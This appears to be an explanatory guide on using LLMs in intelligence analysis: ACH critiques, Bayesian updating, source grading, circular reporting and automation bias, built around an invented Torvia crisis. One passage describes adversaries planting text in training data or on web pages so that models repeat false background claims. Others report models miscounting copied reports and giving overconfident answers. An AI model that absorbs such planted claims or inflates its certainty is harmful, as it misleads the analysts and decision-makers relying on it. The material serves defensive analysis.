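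The matrix also shows a flaw in the scoring rule. Bridging equipment fits an attack better than it fits the other two explanations, but it doesn't affect the totals because ACH ignores positive ratings. In a starker example from Mandel and colleagues, an explanation with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 loses to one with ratings of 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. They suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single contrary report rarely disproves a claim about one government's intentions the way a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white.

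ACH also does not define "consistent". Another analyst could rate the 200 vehicles −1 for the exercise hypothesis because last year's exercise involved half as many, and that hypothesis would then drop to last place.

### What controlled tests found

Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". A 2009 US government manual makes a similar claim without citing evidence.

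The most direct test used 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how they worked, and Mandel and colleagues report the analysts' probability estimates. A random half had a half-day of ACH training and had to use the method, while the others could work as they liked. All the analysts read about a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. They were given the size of each tribe and the probabilities for twelve clues, such as the languages its members spoke. Assuming the clues are independent, the correct answer under probability theory is that the man was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46%.

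| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Average error of the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Checked how a changed assumption would affect the conclusion | 60% | 4% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

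The differences in the first, third and fourth rows could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that ACH made the answers worse, but it also gives no sign that ACH made them better. The neglect of tribe sizes is a clear drawback. On the clues alone, the tiny Acanda tribe is slightly more likely than the others, and only the population figures make the Conda the most likely. ACH has no step for taking such starting probabilities into account.

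ACH helped analysts recognise which clues were useful. But analysts in the ACH group who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than the rest of the group, perhaps because the method gave them a poor way to combine the clues.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy far more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts brought the total cut to 61%. Part of the gain from averaging is mechanical, since averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers.

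Other experiments have had similar results. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadians with degrees whether graffiti in six cases was the work of a gang or a street artist. People who used ACH were no more consistent in their judgements than people who didn't, and they treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. In an earlier study of 24 people, participants showed less confirmation bias with ACH, but only if they had no experience of analysis. Experienced participants had shown less of the bias to begin with.

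*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might help. Mandel co-wrote the review and three of the six experiments, so the case against ACH relies heavily on one group of researchers.

### What defenders of ACH can reply

According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), an Air Force sergeant, Robert Folker, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that ACH had a significant advantage.

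They can also object that real cases don't have exact percentages and truthful prisoners. Karvetski and Mandel designed the graffiti cases to meet this objection, using words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability, and ACH still didn't help. But that test could measure only whether people's judgements were consistent with one another, not whether they were right. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem should do no better on a messy one. This doesn't quite follow, because an analyst with hundreds of conflicting reports may need a matrix more than someone with twelve clear clues.

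The British analysts' rankings were no closer to the correct order with ACH, which weakens another possible defence, that ACH should only rank explanations, not produce probabilities. Heuer also argued that the matrix helps colleagues see where they disagree and leaves a record of how they reached a judgement. Nobody has shown the benefit for groups, and in a study of nine three-person teams that shared an ACH matrix, bias remained in every team. The record is useful even if the judgement is no better, but less so when it doesn't match the judgement, as happened with 36% of the British analysts who used ACH.

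Finally, most of the British analysts in the ACH group didn't follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 counted negative ratings alone, and 19 counted both negative and positive ratings. The experiment therefore tested the effect of training analysts in ACH, rather than ACH as Heuer designed it. Agencies probably most need to know the effect of training, and the analysts' version at least uses all the evidence.

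Given these results, the matrix is worth drawing to find out which reports favour one explanation over another, but the totals at the bottom shouldn't determine the key judgement.

### Which steps an LLM can take over

ACH takes time, which is one reason analysts skip it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now test alternative hypotheses at scale. *AI and ML as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, an essay from the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, expects AI to automate structured techniques and join red teams, but acknowledges that ACH often fails in experiments. Speeding up an unproven procedure isn't much of a gain, so the case for using an LLM depends on how well it does each step.

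Models are good at listing hypotheses. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed the conclusions from 988 research papers, accident reports and similar documents, then asked 15 models what might explain the facts. Another LLM compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those taken from the original documents. However, the comparison rewarded hypotheses for being well argued and distinct, not for turning out to be true.

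The researchers then let the models choose from twelve structured techniques, including ACH. Without the techniques, the 15 models' ratings had spanned about 360 points. With them, Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60, and a model's original strength barely predicted whether it would gain or lose. An agency shouldn't assume that telling a model to "use ACH" will improve its analysis. One problem was that models dropped hypotheses as they worked through the steps. An analyst can guard against this by saving the model's first list and asking about anything missing from the last one.

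**Finding contrary evidence.** *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a system for tracing software faults in heavy vehicles, says that AI agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. The system's designers required each agent to record at least one piece of evidence against its own explanation or state that it had found none. For Torvia, the analyst could easily apply the same rule by asking the assistant for the report that least fits the pressure explanation.

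A model that is required to list an objection may give a trivial one or invent one. A reply of "none found" may only mean that the search missed a relevant report. Palmieri and colleagues found no LLM system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes pointing out where sources disagree.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that finds evidence in a set of documents and marks in a matrix whether each piece supports or opposes each claim. In one demonstration, an analyst compared the judgement that the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years with the judgement that it can't. The matrix showed that most of the evidence, such as dependence on China, described the problem and fitted both judgements. An ordinary summary could easily have presented the same material as support for one side.

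The tool's other demonstrations show why nobody should judge a claim by counting the rows of evidence. When a researcher asked whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, the tool found sixteen pieces of evidence for and four against. But twelve of the sixteen came from four studies in mice, and the drug had failed in a trial on people. In a legal case, setting aside a single report removed half of the support for a claim. Software can check within seconds how setting aside each source in the matrix would change the support for a claim, which may be the best use of an LLM in ACH.

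In Vink and colleagues' tool, the model can propose changes to the argument, but each change takes effect only if a person accepts it. This is a sensible rule for an agency too, because a complete grid of ratings looks more objective than it is. The evidence for the tool so far is the designers' own demonstrations and comments from four professionals, none of whom worked in intelligence.

An analyst can ask a model at any hour to argue that an attack is coming, however unpopular that view is. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that an AI devil's advocate made disagreeing less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But junior members described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and one thought it wasn't worth the mental effort if the outcome stayed the same.

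*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) points out that research on such systems has mostly used simple or generic tasks. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading a model's arguments for both answers helped people mainly on the questions the model had got wrong.

A model can write an equally fluent case for all three explanations, so fluency is not evidence about Torvia. The analyst should look for a report or an assumption they had overlooked. A model may also give in as soon as the analyst objects, so it is better to have it write the whole case in a fresh conversation, without seeing the analyst's draft. In a red-team exercise, a model playing a Torvian general will probably repeat what foreign commentators think such a general would do.

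No published experiment seems to have tested whether an LLM makes ACH more accurate when intelligence analysts use it. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) is a related study that uses ten documents about possible terrorist activity, but it compares models with untrained people instead of testing whether a model helps a person.

### Why three models are not three opinions

If an analyst asks three companies' models to fill in the matrix, their agreement may be falsely reassuring, because the models can share errors after learning from much of the same text and reading the same five reports. The fault-tracing system for heavy vehicles also counts agreement as corroboration when its agents reach the same explanation by different methods. Using different methods makes agreement somewhat more informative, but it doesn't remove these shared errors.

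Suppose that two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right in

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04}\approx 94\%$$

of cases. Now suppose that they tend to fail on the same questions and are both wrong 15% of the time. Each still has an accuracy of 80%, so both are right 75% of the time, and their agreement is right in

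$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.15}\approx 83\%$$

of cases, hardly better than one model alone. An agency can find out which situation it is in by giving both models a few hundred old questions and counting how often they make the same mistake.

ACH makes this problem worse. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. An analyst who adds the three models' verdicts as rows in the matrix would make the same mistake.

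### The build-up in numbers

Bayes' theorem does what the ACH totals can't. It uses the starting probabilities and counts evidence for an explanation as well as evidence against it. For each explanation $H_i$ and a new piece of evidence *E*,

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The likelihood, $P(E\mid H_i)$, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. A British defence handbook already has analysts judge this chance in its version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but they turn their judgements into scores and add them up, whereas Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities.

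Suppose the analyst starts from past years and gives an exercise 60%, pressure 30% and an attack 10%. Tanks then move towards the border, and on 15 March a clear image and a reliable report reveal a field hospital with blood supplies at Dresk. (All the figures are invented, and the other reports are left out to keep the sum short.)

| | Exercise | Pressure | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
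| Likelihood of the tank movements | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability after the tank movements | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood of the field hospital with blood | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Probability × likelihood | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Probability after the field hospital | 19% | 37% | 44% |

The tanks don't change the probabilities because they are equally likely under all three explanations. If the AI lists twenty more items of that kind, the probabilities still won't change, however alarming the list looks, because each item multiplies every column by the same amount. The field hospital alone makes an attack the most likely explanation. The analyst must enter it only once, because counting it twice when it appeared in two models' output would raise the attack figure to 78%.

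The result depends on the accuracy of the likelihoods, and an AI can supply a wrong one that sounds reasonable. For example, it might rate a field hospital stocked with blood as likely in an exercise because armies often practise with field hospitals, without accounting for the fact that blood spoils within weeks and an exercise hardly needs it.

| Likelihood of the field hospital from the AI | Exercise | Pressure | Attack |
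|---|---|---|---|
| All three as above | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 0.20 instead of 0.05 for an exercise | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.50 instead of 0.05 for an exercise | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.55 instead of 0.70 for an attack | 21% | 41% | 38% |

When the value is 0.50, finding a field hospital stocked with blood makes the analyst more confident that Torvia is holding an exercise. The second and fourth rows both contain an error of 0.15, but the error in the second row distorts the result much more because it makes a small number four times as large. An analyst who has time to check only one of the AI's likelihoods should therefore check the smallest, especially if it belongs to the explanation that initially seemed most likely.

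The analyst can also work out how wrong the number would have to be to change the conclusion. The exercise becomes the most likely explanation again once 0.6 times its likelihood exceeds 0.07, which happens at about 0.12. The analyst can then check the archive for blood supplies at earlier Winter Shield exercises. Finding none at the last ten wouldn't settle the matter, because with a 12% chance each year, ten years without any would still happen about 28% of the time.

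## Weighing sources and stating confidence

The field hospital calculation assumed the report of the hospital was reliable. In practice, analysts have to judge how far to trust each source, then tell the minister how much doubt remains. AI can distort both steps, because its summaries may hide where a claim came from and its drafts may state the claim with more certainty than the sources allow.

### Two grades for each report

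NATO and many intelligence services grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter grades the source, mainly on its record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). A number grades the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that the source or the information, respectively, can't be judged yet. The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

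The analyst might grade the Torvian reports like this:

| Report | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of about 200 vehicles | A2 | The agency's own satellite took them, but cloud hid part of the site |
| Ministry statement about an exercise | D3 | The ministry has a motive to say this, though the exercise does take place every March |
| Intercepted fuel order | B2 | The channel has been dependable, but Torvia may know that others are listening |
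| Cancelled leave | C3 | The source has a mixed record and heard it from a relative |
| Videos of bridging equipment | F6 | Nobody knows who filmed them, or when |

The C for the fourth report belongs to the source, not to the relative, whom nobody has graded.

A model could summarise three of these reports as "Torvia has massed armour at Dresk, cancelled leave in two brigades and moved bridging equipment towards the border". Every part of the sentence comes from a report, but claims graded A2, C3 and F6 now sound equally certain. Blending the two grades into a phrase such as "moderately reliable" also loses information. A B4 report is a doubtful claim from a good source, so the analyst should ask how the source knows, whereas a D2 report is a likely claim from a poor source, so the analyst should look for the same information from another source.

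Retrieval can lose the grades before the model writes anything, because a grade printed at the top of a report may end up in a different passage from the claim it applies to. An agency can prevent this by attaching the grade to every passage.

People don't always grade the two separately either. Research in the 1960s found that people assigning the codes mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains interpreted the codes ambiguously or inconsistently in about a third of cases. American rules call for a description in words, which is even easier to lose in a summary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) lists what this description can cover, including the source's access, motives and expertise, the age of the information and possible deception.

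### What models treat as credible

A model also judges credibility, and its judgements can differ from the analyst's. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models claims supported by bad statistics. When a model saw a claim alone and had to review the statistics, it criticised the claim every time. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the models questioned it far less often, and usually endorsed the source even when they did. Misplaced technical jargon did not make a source more credible to the models, but precise numbers did, even impossible ones. An analyst who wants a model to find a weak report should therefore give it one report at a time.

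*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models which read images as well as text have built-in judgements about the credibility of news outlets. The study covered only eight outlets, mostly English-language ones, and compared the models' judgements with disputed ratings from a rating service. It can't show how a model would treat a Torvian newspaper, but it gives the analyst a reason to check whether a summary changes when the outlets' names are removed.

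Repetition can outweigh these preferences. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models preferred a high-credibility source to social media, but all of them switched when the social media claim appeared twice. They also preferred repeated information when the repetition added no new source.

### Material made to deceive

Adversaries have always planted false reports, but AI makes this easier. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that AI agents can now run thousands of fake accounts and produce false articles and satellite images, so the open sources that military planners rely on may stop reflecting reality. He wants AI to filter this material and people on the ground to supply first-hand observation. He does not measure how much false material has already reached intelligence systems, and he runs a consultancy that specialises in intelligence analysis. But the two remedies do cover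 different weaknesses, because a filter can process millions of posts and an observer near Dresk can see whether the trains exist.

Some planted text is meant for models rather than human readers. It can enter a model's training data and shape what the model treats as common knowledge, or it can sit on a web page until a retrieval system fetches it. Suppose dozens of obscure sites state that Winter Shield doubles in size every other year. No analyst would cite those sites, but a model might repeat the claim as background and make 200 vehicles look normal. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only in benign conditions, although others had documented such attacks, so a good score on those tests doesn't show how a system would perform against an adversary.

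Human reporting is vulnerable too. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, expects in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that sources who have lost their access, or who want more money, will use AI to invent plausible reports and supporting documents. Extensive, consistent detail is therefore weaker evidence that a source is genuine than it was when few people had the skill to keep up such a story for long.

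Mulligan nevertheless argues that human sources will become more valuable, because an agency can test them over time and use them to check technical collection. For example, someone in the ministry might know whether a call in an intercept really took place. This check works only if the agency has tested the source against facts the source could not have looked up or guessed. A new source should still be rated F (reliability cannot be judged), even if the story is excellent.

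He also mentions a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even 98% is less decisive than it sounds. If one source in 20 is a fabricator and the system is right 98% of the time about both groups, the chance that a flagged source is lying is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.98}{0.05\times 0.98+0.95\times 0.02}\approx 72\%$$

At 80% accuracy it would be about 17%, and most of the people it flagged would be honest.

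Experts may not notice that a text is fake if they read it without outside help. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021), ten cybersecurity professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each labelled 56 short reports as true or fake. Half of the reports were real, and a language model had written the rest.

| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 206 of 280 (74%) | 74 of 280 (26%) |
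| Fake reports | 220 of 280 (79%) | 60 of 280 (21%) |

The professionals accepted fake reports about as often as real ones, and the small difference could be due to chance. Overall they were right 47.5% of the time. (The paper's text gives 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The study is small, and the participants could not search for anything, whereas a working analyst would look for a second source. But the model was GPT-2, very weak by today's standards, and the fakes the professionals caught tended to contain more language errors, of which current models make few. Because the writing reveals so little, it is better to judge a report by where it came from and what else supports it.

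### One report counted three times

Circular reporting occurs when several reports that seem independent come from one source. Suppose a news agency quotes an unnamed official who says Torvia is evacuating villages near the border. Two newspapers reprint the story, and an AI summary states that "three outlets report an evacuation".

Before reading any of this, the analyst gives the claim a 25% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. The agency's story is three times likelier to appear if the claim is true. Multiplying the odds by three gives

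$$\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times 3=1$$

or a probability of 50%. If the analyst treats the three stories as independent, the same sum becomes

$$\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times 3^3=9$$

or 90%. The evidence is the same in both cases, and 50% is the right answer.

The mistake is to reuse the factor of three. Once the analyst has seen the first story, $E_1$, the second, $E_2$, should change the odds on the claim *H* only by

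$$\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{not }H)}$$

A newspaper that reprints everything from the agency would have printed the story whether or not it was true, so this ratio is 1. If each newspaper first made a quick call to the border region, the ratio might be 1.2, and the two reprints together would raise the probability from 50% to about 59%.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether four models make this mistake. It measured how often they accepted a claim after reading one report or three copies of it, with or without information about where the copies came from.

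| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies and a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

A model that counted sources correctly would accept three copies of a report about as often as a single report. The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted the claim far more often when three outlets carried it. They still accepted it too often when told about the shared source, while Gemini Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, as if the note were a warning that the story was false. With the table of origins, none of the four models came close to its acceptance rate for a single report.

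It is therefore safer to remove the copies before the model reads the reports. Software can group reports that cite the same agency story or share long runs of text, and pass on one from each group. It will miss some rewritten versions, and these matter because Gemini Pro accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording. For any claim that supports a key judgement, the analyst should trace each report to the person or sensor that first observed the event, and count those original sources instead of the reports.

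### Probability and confidence

After weighing the sources, the analyst has to express two kinds of uncertainty in the assessment. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes probability as the likelihood that a statement is true, and analytic confidence as how sound and stable the basis for that probability is.

Imagine two analysts who both put the chance of an attack at 25%. One relies on a long and varied record that no single report would change much. The other is waiting for a clear image of the southern third of Dresk. If it shows a field hospital, that analyst will go up to 70%, and if it doesn't, down to 10%. For the figures to be consistent, the analyst must also think there is a 25% chance of seeing a hospital, because

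$$0.25\times 0.70+0.75\times 0.10=0.25$$

Both should write "unlikely", but the second should state lower confidence. A minister who knows this may wait a day for the image before moving troops.

Probability and confidence partly depend on each other. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. A probability near 100% leaves little room for doubt about its basis.

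The paper describes decades of confusion over confidence levels in the United States. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons used them without explaining them. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence but didn't define the levels, and agencies disagreed about the criteria. Readers struggled most when a probability and a confidence level appeared together, so the 2015 version bars analysts from putting both in one sentence. The Torvian assessment follows that rule. However, according to the paper, "moderate confidence" appears to be the default for most products, so the minister learns more from the explanation that follows it.

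British analysts choose high, moderate or low confidence based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also write a statement that names the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For Torvia, the way to reduce it would be another satellite pass over Dresk.

### Two scales of probability words

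Both countries tie probability words to numerical ranges:

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
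| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The scales differ most just below 50%. A 42% chance of an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the two phrases could lead ministers to quite different decisions. The British scale also has gaps, including one at exactly 50%, where the evacuation claim ended up.

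An LLM learns these words from novels and newspapers as well as official documents, so its use of "unlikely" may match neither scale. It may also copy "unlikely" from an American report into a British draft, although the word covers a narrower range on the British scale. The UK government warns its analysts against sentences such as "Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one. A model's draft may contain several such sentences.

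An agency can test its own model by giving it sentences containing each probability term and asking for a percentage, then giving it percentages and asking for the term. It should run the test with and without the official scale in the prompt, and use realistic sentences about wars and elections, because people read the same word differently depending on the subject. A model that passes can use the vocabulary, but its probability estimates may still be wrong.

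### How far to trust a model's percentage

A set of probabilities is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, an agency can sort a model's statements into *K* groups by stated probability and compare each group with the outcomes:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k-c_k\rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of statements in group *k*, *N* is the total, $c_k$ is the group's average stated probability and $a_k$ is the share that proved true. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 40 statements and 28 are true, that group's gap is 20 percentage points. In a small sample, a gap this large can arise by chance. With only ten statements at 90%, a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

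An LLM's next-word probabilities don't directly measure its confidence in a fact, because the model can spread its probability over several ways of stating that fact. When an analyst asks how sure a model is, the reply is also generated text, and only a record of the model's past answers can show how reliable it is.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real threat reports. The models were inconsistent, and their confidence was poorly calibrated in both extracting and generating information. Giving them examples or extra training did not effectively fix these problems. Newer models have replaced them, but Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 guess excessively, which is consistent with overconfidence.

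AI systems' probabilities look more reliable in forecasting contests, since a system can't match expert forecasters on the Brier score if its probabilities are badly off. But the best entries are purpose-built, and their results don't apply to the "80% confident" a chatbot adds to its reading of an intercept.

Even a well-calibrated percentage could mislead an analyst who doesn't know how to use it. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, it remains unclear how analysts respond to uncertainty information from AI models and how much it affects their reliance on the models.

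### What British officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied the people who read intelligence assessments. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) produced it at the request of two British bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and other officials, then gave 16 senior officials a fictional case about election security in which part of the intelligence came from an AI classifier.

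The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other sources. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to determine its cause. They would open an investigation because of it, but would not take high-stakes action without support from sources they could interpret. By that standard, the minister might accept an AI count of vehicles at Dresk but want other evidence before believing an AI explanation of why they are there. That evidence has to be independent, because a human-written report based on the same images would reassure the officials without giving them new information.

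Officials also differed in how much technical detail they could use. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the system. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out, including one who said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel able to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend writing the assessment so that any reader can understand it, providing technical information on request, and offering a short optional briefing before a major decision.

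Most interviewees thought that a finished assessment usually only needs to say that AI played a part. If that part was minor, even this may be unnecessary, and details about a tool may lead readers to give it too much weight. But if an AI error would invalidate the conclusion, the minister needs to know more.

One proposal for analysts is to reduce a model's technical measurements to two, accuracy and past consistency, and combine them into a single rating that helps determine both the probability word and the confidence statement. A single rating would be convenient, but it has the same weakness as merging the two grades of the Admiralty Code. A model can be consistently wrong, and an analyst who sees only the combined rating can't tell whether to distrust this answer or the model in general. It would be better for the analyst to keep both measurements, even if the minister doesn't see them.

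The exercise involved only 16 people, who knew that researchers were watching them, and a classifier is simpler than an LLM that drafts explanations. Officials have since had nearly three more years to get used to AI. The researchers expected officials to want less reassurance as they became more familiar with it. The analyst's own wording would then matter more, because fewer readers would ask for reassurance.

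### Wording a judgement that rests partly on AI output

Suppose a model has sorted 5,000 social media posts about Dresk and drafted the sentence "Multiple sources confirm with high confidence that Torvia is likely preparing to attack." The analyst can turn this draft into a usable judgement in six steps.

1. **Count the origins.** Trace the "multiple sources" to whoever first observed something, and grade each one from the original report. Here 40 posts turn out to share three videos.
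2. **Delete the model's probability and confidence words.** "Confirm", "likely" and "high confidence" should not influence the next two steps.
3. **Choose a number, then the word.** The analyst decides on 30% and looks up the term on the service's own scale. A model's percentage can prompt a second look, but shouldn't go into an average unless the agency has tested that model on similar questions.
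4. **Set the confidence separately.** Ask which single finding would change the number most, and how likely it is to turn up.
5. **Decide what to disclose about the AI.** If its error could change the judgement, describe what it did and what nobody has checked. Otherwise a general note is enough.
6. **Test the wording on a colleague.** Ask what percentage they would infer. If they say 10% or 60%, rewrite it.

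The result might read:

> Torvia is unlikely to attack Selland in the next 60 days. We have low confidence in this judgement. Cloud hid part of the Dresk site, and a field hospital there would make an attack likely. The only report of cancelled leave is second-hand. An AI system selected the videos we used from about 5,000 posts. Analysts watched those videos but have not checked the posts the system rejected. A clear image of Dresk would do most to raise our confidence.

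## Reviewing a draft without deferring to the machine

Every check described so far depends on a person who will overrule the model when the sources don't support its claims. Automation bias makes people less willing to do that. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a short review of the research, describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as a reviewer would by leaving the invented field hospital in the Torvian draft. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't point out, as a reviewer would by never asking about the cloud over Dresk because the draft doesn't mention it.

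### Why a reviewer lets an error through

Readers often take good writing as a sign of careful thought. Pfaff warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that confident, well-structured AI prose mimics human reasoning, which makes it harder to judge whether anyone understood the subject. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. A reviewer who feels they already understand the subject sees no reason to open the five reports.

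Time pressure adds to the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot on their minds. In the essay *Judgment Under tempo* (September 2026), Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and output that is easy to take in, so analysts who work on them gradually find it harder to build deep understanding or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error that would alert a manager, which also makes the claim hard to test. Edmondson wants analysts to choose their "posture" explicitly. For Torvia, that might mean marking the paper as either a quick update or a considered judgement, so nobody later mistakes one for the other.

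Long runs of correct output also make people less careful. A 2016 review of the research found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. People who search images for a target also miss it more often when it is rare, an effect that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mentions in connection with reviewing AI drafts. Suppose that one statement in 500 is wrong and each paper contains 50 statements. The chance that a reviewer finds nothing to correct in ten papers in a row, because there is nothing, is

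$$0.998^{500}\approx 0.37$$

After ten clean papers, most people will read the eleventh less closely. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, even though there are fewer of them.

The design of the review software also affects how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer. If a reviewer can accept a paragraph with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the agency should expect more errors to survive.

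*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in a neighbouring field, cybersecurity. They work in security operations centres, the teams that watch computer networks for attacks. False alarms have long been the main burden of that job, but as the interviewees hand more work to LLMs, they worry more about missing attacks because everyone relied on the model. Most rejected LLMs for core decisions such as analysing an incident, though they also felt that competition left them little choice about adopting the technology.

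### Experiments on national-security decisions

Both trusting and distrusting machines have led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite problem aboard the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Researchers call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion.

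Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They gave an answer, saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

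| Easier rounds, with AI advice | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The middle row is the most useful for oversight. These participants had already committed to an answer and could check it against the guide, yet even the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

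Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the cadets' count seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Their figures cover 516 trials, almost the same as the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which was about 236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519.

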